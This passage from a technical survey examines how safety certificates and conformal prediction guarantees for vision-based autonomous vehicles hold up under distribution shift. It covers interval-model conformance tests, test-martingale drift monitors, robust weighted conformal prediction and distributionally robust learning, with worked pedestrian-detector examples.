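A closed-loop safety proof contains many conditional distributions, one for each state of the vehicle. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* tests them together. Its safety proof uses confidence intervals in place of exact error frequencies (an interval Markov model), and the question for a new environment is whether the frequencies there also lie within those intervals. The method answers with a probability:

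1. Record the true state and the camera-based estimate many times in the new environment, and count the estimates in each tile of the state space.
2. For each tile, start with a uniform prior over all possible sets of error frequencies, and update it with the counts.
3. Draw many sets of frequencies from the resulting posterior distribution. The share that falls inside the model's intervals is the probability that the tile conforms.
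4. Take the median of these probabilities over all tiles.

As an example of step 3, suppose a proof holds for any miss rate between 8% and 17% when the detector is used in fog. In a new country, the detector misses 39 of 200 pedestrians in fog. The posterior probability that its miss rate there is within the proof's range is about 16%.

In the first case study, a simulated vehicle must reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. This is the navigation task with a certified success probability of at least 58%. The new environments add a constant bias to the vehicle's estimate of the waypoint's position, and each supplies 1,000 recorded runs.

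| Environment | Bias | Actual success rate | Median probability of conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (four samples) | 0 | 100% | 0.65–0.78 |
| Shifted, mildest | 2.45 | 50.5% | 0.00 |
| Shifted, middle of the range | 2.70 | 17.6% | 0.00 |
| Shifted, most severe | 3.00 | 2.5% | 0.00 |

All ten shifted environments scored zero, so the method separated them perfectly from the unchanged one. However, the test left out biases between 0 and 2.45 because it was unclear whether those environments lay outside the model. In every shifted environment tested, the vehicle failed about half the time or more, which an engineer would notice without statistics.

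The second case study is the mountain car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from noisy images. The model has 1,008 tiles with 100 observations each, and certifies a success probability of 99.91% from two starting states, in both of which the car is near the goal and moving fast. The 50 further runs used for validation had the same level of image noise as the training data, so they show how the method behaves without a shift. As in the first study, wider intervals lower the certified safety but make a new environment more likely to conform.

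The certificate also depends on the probability that every tile conforms, not on the median, because the accompanying theorem requires the whole new environment to lie inside the model. A median of 0.78 means that half of the tiles have a probability of 0.78 or less. The method treats the tiles separately, so the probability that they all conform is the product of their individual probabilities. With the 576 tiles of the first study, even a probability of 0.99 in every tile gives a product of only 0.3%. The paper suggests concentrating on the states that the vehicle visits most, which seems right, since an error in a tile it rarely enters does little harm. For now, the score is more useful as a warning than as part of a guarantee.

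### Monitoring after deployment

Once the car is on the road, labels arrive gradually, and the manufacturer wants to know as soon as possible if an assumption has failed. Checking an ordinary statistical test every day would eventually produce a false alarm. Test martingales avoid this by measuring the evidence as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the assumption. The gambler starts with one unit and bets at odds that are fair if the assumption holds. In that case, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20, however long monitoring continues.

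Suppose we assume that the detector misses at most 12% of pedestrians in fog. After each labelled encounter in fog, the wealth doubles if the detector missed the pedestrian and is multiplied by 0.864 if it detected them. At a miss rate of 12%, the average factor is 1, so the bet is fair. If the real rate has risen to 24%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 55 encounters in fog, or about 275 encounters of all kinds in the northern country. More fog alone does not raise an alarm, because the wealth depends only on the detector's results in fog.

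*WATCH* (2025) extends this idea to inputs without named conditions. It ranks each new score among the old ones, weighted by an estimated density ratio as in weighted conformal prediction, and bets that the ranks are not uniform. If the weights can correct for a shift in the inputs, the ranks stay uniform and the wealth does not grow. The wealth grows after a conditional shift, or after an input shift too extreme for the weights to correct. The engineer can tell these two cases apart by testing the inputs alone, since a purely conditional shift does not change their distribution.

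*The Premise Is the Problem* (October 2026) lists other recent monitors. Some use a small number of true labels to bound the running failure rate. Others work on unlabelled data, using a second model to predict the first model's errors. The second model was also trained on earlier data, so a conditional shift can make its predictions wrong too.

The paper's main concern is that such monitors themselves assume the scores are exchangeable when nothing has changed. Neighbouring scores in a time series often depend on each other, and overlapping data or continual adaptation of the model can strengthen this dependence. If a camera's detector misses the same pedestrian in ten successive frames and the monitor counts every frame, the wealth grows by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a single pedestrian sets off the alarm. Counting each encounter once removes most of this dependence, but encounters on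 the same foggy trip are still dependent because the fog affects them all.

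## Combining a structured model with a small ambiguity ball

In the previous section, a structured certificate C had to be loosened to C + η when the real target lay within total variation distance η of the structured set. An engineer can build in a similar allowance from the start by using an ambiguity set that contains every distribution within a radius ρ of some member of the structured set. The structured model then covers the part of the shift that the engineer can measure or name, such as the mix of weather, and the small ambiguity ball covers any other changes.

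### What a small remainder costs

The engineer knows the northern country's mix of weather, so the structured set has a single member, which combines that mix with the old miss rate in each condition. Its overall miss rate is 5.0%. A total variation ball of radius 0.02 around it allows the outcome to change in up to 2% of encounters for any reason, which raises the bound to 7.0%.

Alternatively, suppose that the split between hits and misses within each kind of weather may change by a KL divergence of at most 0.01. The Bernoulli formula from the first section, with p = 5.0% and ρ = 0.01, then gives about 8.4%. (Solving it for each condition separately gives a slightly tighter 8.1%.)

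A ball around P has to reach northern weather before it can allow for anything else. With total variation that takes a radius of up to 0.62, and the bound is 64%. For KL divergence, the chain rule shows how the radius divides:

D_KL(Q‖P) = D_KL(Q_X‖P_X) + E_Q[D_KL(Q_{Y|X}‖P_{Y|X})].

Here X is the weather and Y is a hit or a miss. The change in the weather contributes 0.83 and the remainder 0.01, so the ball needs a radius of 0.84 and certifies 38%.

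| KL remainder | Ball around the reweighted distribution | Ball around P that contains the same targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 37.9% |
| 0.001 | 6.0% | 37.9% |
| 0.01 | 8.4% | 38.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.2% | 39.4% |
| 0.1 | 17.3% | 40.8% |

The right-hand column hardly changes because nearly all of that radius covers the change in weather, which reweighting accounts for exactly. Even a small KL radius still raises the bound noticeably. For small ρ, the bound exceeds p by roughly √(2ρp(1 − p)), so a radius of 0.001 already adds a percentage point.

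Remainders of this size cover modest errors in the structure. If half of the northern fog is dense, the true miss rate is 6.5% and both bounds hold. If all of it is dense, the miss rate in fog is 32%, the overall rate is 9.0% and both bounds fail. No KL remainder can cover snow if the test data contain none, so that case needs a total variation remainder.

### Weighted robust conformal prediction

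Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, apply this idea to prediction sets. Their ambiguity set contains every Q with

D_f(Q_{Y|X=x} ‖ P_{Y|X=x}) ≤ ρ for almost every input x.

The distribution of the inputs may change in any way, provided that overlap holds. The method combines weighted conformal prediction with the f-divergence ball of Cauchois and colleagues:

1. Split the labelled nominal data in half. Train the predictor on one half and compute the scores of the other half, which serves for calibration.
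2. Split the unlabelled target inputs in half as well. Use one of these halves and the nominal training inputs to estimate the density ratios with a classifier, and apply them to the other half. Then swap the two halves and repeat.
3. For each new target input, weight the scores as in weighted conformal prediction.
4. Take the threshold at level g⁻¹(1 − δ) instead of 1 − δ.

As in the first section, the function g gives the lowest coverage that a ball of radius ρ permits. With ρ = 0 the procedure is ordinary weighted conformal prediction, and with no covariate shift it is the method of Cauchois and colleagues.

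In the earlier distance-interval example, with 99 calibration encounters, northern weights and a 90% target, a KL remainder of 0.01 gives a level of 93.7% in step 4. The threshold for a new encounter at night rises from the second-largest calibration error to the largest, and for one in clear weather from the third-largest to the second-largest. With a KL ball of radius 0.84 around P instead, a finite interval would require more than 110,000 calibration encounters.

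#### The guarantee

If the density ratio is known, coverage is at least g(g⁻¹(1 − δ)) for every Q in the set. This is at least 1 − δ whenever g(1) ≥ 1 − δ, which always holds for KL and chi-squared divergence. For total variation it requires ρ ≤ δ. (Ai and Ren print the condition as δ ≥ ρ/2, which fits f(t) = |t − 1| and not the halved version that they define.) The proof takes four steps:

1. Fix the calibration data and the new input x. Whether the prediction set contains the label is then a yes-or-no event, so its probability under Q is at least g applied to its probability under P.
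2. Average over the target inputs. Because g is convex, Jensen's inequality says that the average of g is at least g of the average.
3. That average is the coverage under a pure covariate shift, which weighted conformal prediction keeps at g⁻¹(1 − δ) or more.
4. Since g never decreases, coverage under Q is at least g(g⁻¹(1 − δ)).

The bound would also hold if ρ limited only the average divergence over target inputs, because that average is the divergence between Q and the reweighted P. When half of the northern fog is dense, the divergence between old and new outcomes is 0.023 in fog and zero elsewhere. A limit of 0.01 on every input excludes this case, even though the average divergence is below 0.005.

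With an estimated ratio ŵ, scaled to mean 1, coverage may fall short by a further

½ · g′(g⁻¹(1 − δ)) · E_P|ŵ(X) − w(X)|,

where g′ is the slope of g. This is the total variation penalty from the section on covariate shift, multiplied by the slope. For a KL remainder of 0.01 and a 90% target the slope is about 1.25, so weights that could cost 4 points of coverage without the ball could cost 5 with it.

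Ai and Ren also give a debiased variant for high-dimensional inputs, where ŵ is often inaccurate. The variant fits a second model that predicts the distribution of the score from the input. The loss of coverage then depends on the product of the errors in ŵ and the second model, so it is small if either one is accurate, apart from sampling error.

### Tests against a ball on the joint distribution

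Ai and Ren compared their method with a single ball around the joint distribution of inputs and labels. To make the comparison fair, they used the chain rule to set that ball's radius to ρ + D_KL(Q_X‖P_X), and estimated the second term from the density ratios.

The simulation has 50 normally distributed covariates and an outcome that depends linearly on ten of them, plus noise. In the target distribution, the means of two covariates move by η in opposite directions, which adds η² to the joint ball's radius. Large noise values also become 1.59 times as likely and small ones 0.96 times as likely. This conditional shift has a KL divergence of 0.01. The intended coverage is 90%, and each of 100 runs uses 2,000 labelled examples, half of them for calibration.

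The table gives the calibration levels that the formulas require when ρ is exactly 0.01 and the covariate shift is known.

| Shift η | KL divergence of the covariate shift | Level for the combined set | Level for the joint ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 93.7% | 99.994% |

With 1,000 calibration scores, any level above about 99.9% makes the interval infinite, and in the experiments the joint ball often returned infinite intervals. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction gave short intervals but missed the 90% target. The combined method and its debiased variant had almost exactly 90% coverage at the true ρ, and their coverage stayed reasonably close to 90% as ρ increased to 0.025.

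The match is nearly perfect partly because the simulated conditional shift is the worst one in the ball for a perfect predictor. Under P, 93.7% of the noise lies within the cut-off of 1.86, compared with 90% under Q. A milder shift with the same divergence would have produced coverage above the target. The same design shows roughly how a wrong radius affects coverage. With exact weights and a perfect predictor, coverage would be 86.4% with no ball, 89.0% with half the correct radius and 92.7% with 2.5 times the correct radius.

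Ai and Ren then used three real datasets, with a coverage target of 80%:

- In data based on a study of 10,391 school students, they predicted how the students who had not received a lesson on learning would have done with it. They simulated the outcomes and hid two of the ten covariates to create a conditional shift.
- In US census data, they predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, calibrating in New York and testing in South Dakota.
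- In two studies of COVID-19 headlines, they calibrated on 811 participants of the original study and predicted how willing the 1,583 participants of its replication were to share headlines.

In each case, ordinary and weighted conformal prediction fell below 80% coverage, although reweighting helped a little on the census and headline data. The joint ball was overly conservative. The combined method came close to 80% over a wide range of ρ, with much shorter intervals or smaller sets than the joint ball. But identifying that range requires labelled target data, and an engineer who needs the method will usually have little of it.

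### A hidden factor as the remainder

A conditional shift often comes from an unrecorded factor. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (Jin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) studies this problem in causal inference, where one may want to know how untreated people would have fared with a treatment. The outcomes of treated people predict this poorly if the two groups differ in a hidden factor U. For example, if the treatment is smoking and the outcome is lung cancer, U could be a gene that makes both more likely.

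The strength of the hidden factor is the ratio

OR(x, u) = (odds of treatment given x) / (odds of treatment given x and u),

which equals 1 everywhere if U has no influence on who gets treated. A common older model requires the ratio to lie between 1/Γ and Γ for everyone. The f-sensitivity model only requires the average of f(OR), among treated people with the same x, to be at most ρ, with a matching condition for the untreated. If U is normally distributed and shifts the log-odds of treatment in proportion to its value, no finite Γ works, because a few people have extreme values of U. The KL version of the average is still only about 0.41 when one unit of U shifts the log-odds by 1. (Jin, Ren and Zhou print 0.2, half of what their integral gives.)

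They prove that, for each x, the distribution of outcomes under treatment then differs between the two groups by an f-divergence of at most ρ. The distribution of x in each group is observable. The distribution of the missing outcomes therefore belongs to the kind of set that Ai and Ren use, which combines a measurable covariate shift with a ball on Y given X. Ai and Ren apply their method to predict individual treatment effects.

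For the detector, being part of the test data corresponds to the treatment, and fog density can be the hidden factor. If a fifth of the fog is dense in the test data and half of it is dense in the north, the KL divergence between the two density distributions is 0.22. This is a valid radius for misses in fog, but it is about ten times the required 0.023, because most of the difference in density does not affect whether the detector succeeds. Averaged over northern encounters, the radius is 0.045 and the bound is 12.7%, compared with a true rate of 6.5%. The bound is loose, but the engineer can make an informed judgment about fog density, which is hard to do for a divergence between misses.

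### A learned family with a correction for its error

The structured part can also be a parametric family that a network has learned. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues plan the path of a vehicle that has to avoid two others. They assume that an observable environment parameter θ, such as traffic density, determines how the others move. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model on recordings from several environments, so that it generates errors of the trajectory predictor for any given θ.
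2. During deployment, observe θ for a short time and generate several hundred errors for that value.
3. Find the conformal threshold from the generated errors, using the largest scaled error over all times and vehicles as the score, so that one threshold covers the whole run.
4. Enlarge the threshold by a radius r that bounds the distance between generated and real scores, and plan a route that stays clear of the resulting regions.

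If r is large enough and the planner finds a permitted route at every step, the vehicle stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

The experiments use a simulated two-lane corridor. Across ten test environments, the other vehicles' destinations shift progressively further sideways, and θ is the vehicles' average sideways speed. Five environments supplied training data for the diffusion model, and the other five were new to it. The coverage target was 90%.

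| Planner | Source of the errors | Correction r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calibration | One recorded environment | none | Frequent safety violations when the car plans only once |
| Family alone | Generated for the observed θ | none | Some violations when the car plans only once |
| Family and estimated ball | Generated for the observed θ | Estimated from test recordings | Target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten |
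| Family and calculated ball | Generated for the observed θ | Calculated from the diffusion model's error | Target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten |

When the car replanned at every step, collisions became rarer even for the planners whose coverage was too low, so safety in this simulator is a weaker test than coverage. Generating 500 to 1,000 errors kept the computation under half a second per step, compared with the simulation's time step of an eighth of a second.

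The calculated correction has a theoretical gap. It comes from a bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance, which limits the average squared movement of the scores, but the planner uses it as an ∞-Wasserstein radius, which limits how far any single score can move. A few real errors could be much larger than the generated ones without violating the 2-Wasserstein bound.

All ten environments belong to the family that θ describes, and four of the five new ones lie between training environments. The study therefore does not test a change that θ does not capture, such as a wet road, and it uses no camera images. Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work the cases where other vehicles react to the car's plans and where conditions shift several times during a run. The results show that the family needs a correction. They do not show how much conservatism the family saves compared with a ball alone,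 because the study includes no planner with a ball around the single recorded environment.

### Balls around groups, transformations and sources

When the mix of conditions is unknown, a separate ball can be placed around each condition's distribution. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let the shares of recorded groups change freely, as in group DRO, and also let each group's distribution move within an ∞-Wasserstein ball. They measure distance between a network's internal features rather than pixels. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* does the same with a 1-Wasserstein ball. For the detector, free shares and a total variation ball of 0.02 around each condition would give a worst-case miss rate of 14%, two points above the miss rate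 in fog.

Jo and colleagues set the radius of a group with n examples to ε/√n. With 800 clear encounters and 50 in fog, the radius for fog is four times as large. This is sensible if the main worry is that 50 encounters represent fog badly. It makes less sense for a real change in the fog, since collecting more test data does not change the fog in the north. Jo and colleagues did find that merely redistributing a rare group's examples between the training and test sets made leading robust methods fail, while their own method continued to do well.

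*Structured Robustness for Distribution Shifts* (Darzi and Marx, 2025) presents STAR, a method that starts from known transformations that leave the label unchanged. It puts an f-divergence ball around each transformed copy of the training data, so an adversary first picks a transformation and then reweights the transformed data. With no transformations, STAR is ordinary robust training. Darzi and Marx report better results than their baselines on synthetic data and images. The same construction can extend a certificate. For simulated fog, adding a total variation ball of 0.02 around every density raises the bound from 12.6% to 14.6%, before sampling error.

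With data from several places, another structure is possible. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) and *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) assume that the target's distribution of Y given X is a mixture of the sources' distributions. The 2026 paper also lets the input distribution vary within a small Wasserstein ball around the unlabelled target data. The grey shapes in fog were pedestrians 10% of the time on motorways and 40% in northern towns, so the set allows any rate between these two if the same mixing weights apply to all images. It excludes a town where the rate is 50%, and no amount of data from the two sources can show whether such towns exist.

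### Choosing the remaining radius

Ai and Ren suggest that an engineer with some labelled target data estimate an upper limit on ρ. The guarantee holds if the estimate is at least as large as the true value. For an engineer without such data, they suggest computing the result for a range of radii and weighing the added robustness against its drawbacks. For a contract, it may be easier to work backwards from the permitted miss rate. If the northern detector may miss at most 10% of pedestrians, the reweighted 5.0% leaves room for a KL remainder of 0.021 or a total variation remainder of 0.05. The total variation figure is easier to discuss because it means that the outcome may change in one encounter out of twenty.

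Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, suggest using the observed covariate shift to predict the size of the unobserved conditional shift. They analysed 680 studies from 65 sites, in which laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments on different populations. Adjusting for age, gender, education and similar variables did not give intervals with valid coverage. However, the remaining conditional shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift when each was measured in units of its own standard deviation. Intervals calculated by treating the covariate shift as an upper bound on the conditional shift had valid coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

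They explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random influences disturb the population, and they warn against using the model where someone has deliberately changed who takes part. Selling a car in a new country is closer to a deliberate change. If we apply the rule to the northern country anyway, it allows the miss rate to rise 16.5 points above the reweighted 5.0%, to 21.5%. The chi-squared ball alone gave 23.0%, so almost all the benefit of the structured model is lost.

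Training can also make the remainder smaller. Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, reweight for the covariate shift and train the predictor's internal features so that the rest of the shift has less effect on the scores. On six datasets, this cut the gap between actual and intended coverage to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. A certificate still has to account for the remaining gap.

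The engineer still has to choose a size without knowing the right one, this time for the remainder instead of the ball around P. But because the remainder is smaller, having to increase it by the same proportion raises the bound less. Doubling the remainder from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the bound from 8.4% to 9.9%, while doubling the radius of the KL ball around P from 0.83 to 1.66 raises its bound from 38% to 60%.

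But the remaining part is also the hardest to measure. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) calls accurate estimation of the two conditional distributions intractable in practice, particularly with many variables, and uses the distance between the joint distributions instead. Separating the two parts was supposed to avoid relying on that distance. Labelled target data would again make the assumption less necessary. If the detector misses 10 of 200 labelled pedestrians in the north, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 8.4%. This matches the combined bound with a KL remainder of 0.01 but requires no assumption about the weather. Without those labels, the engineer has to judge whether a radius of 0.01 is large enough to cover everything they did not record.
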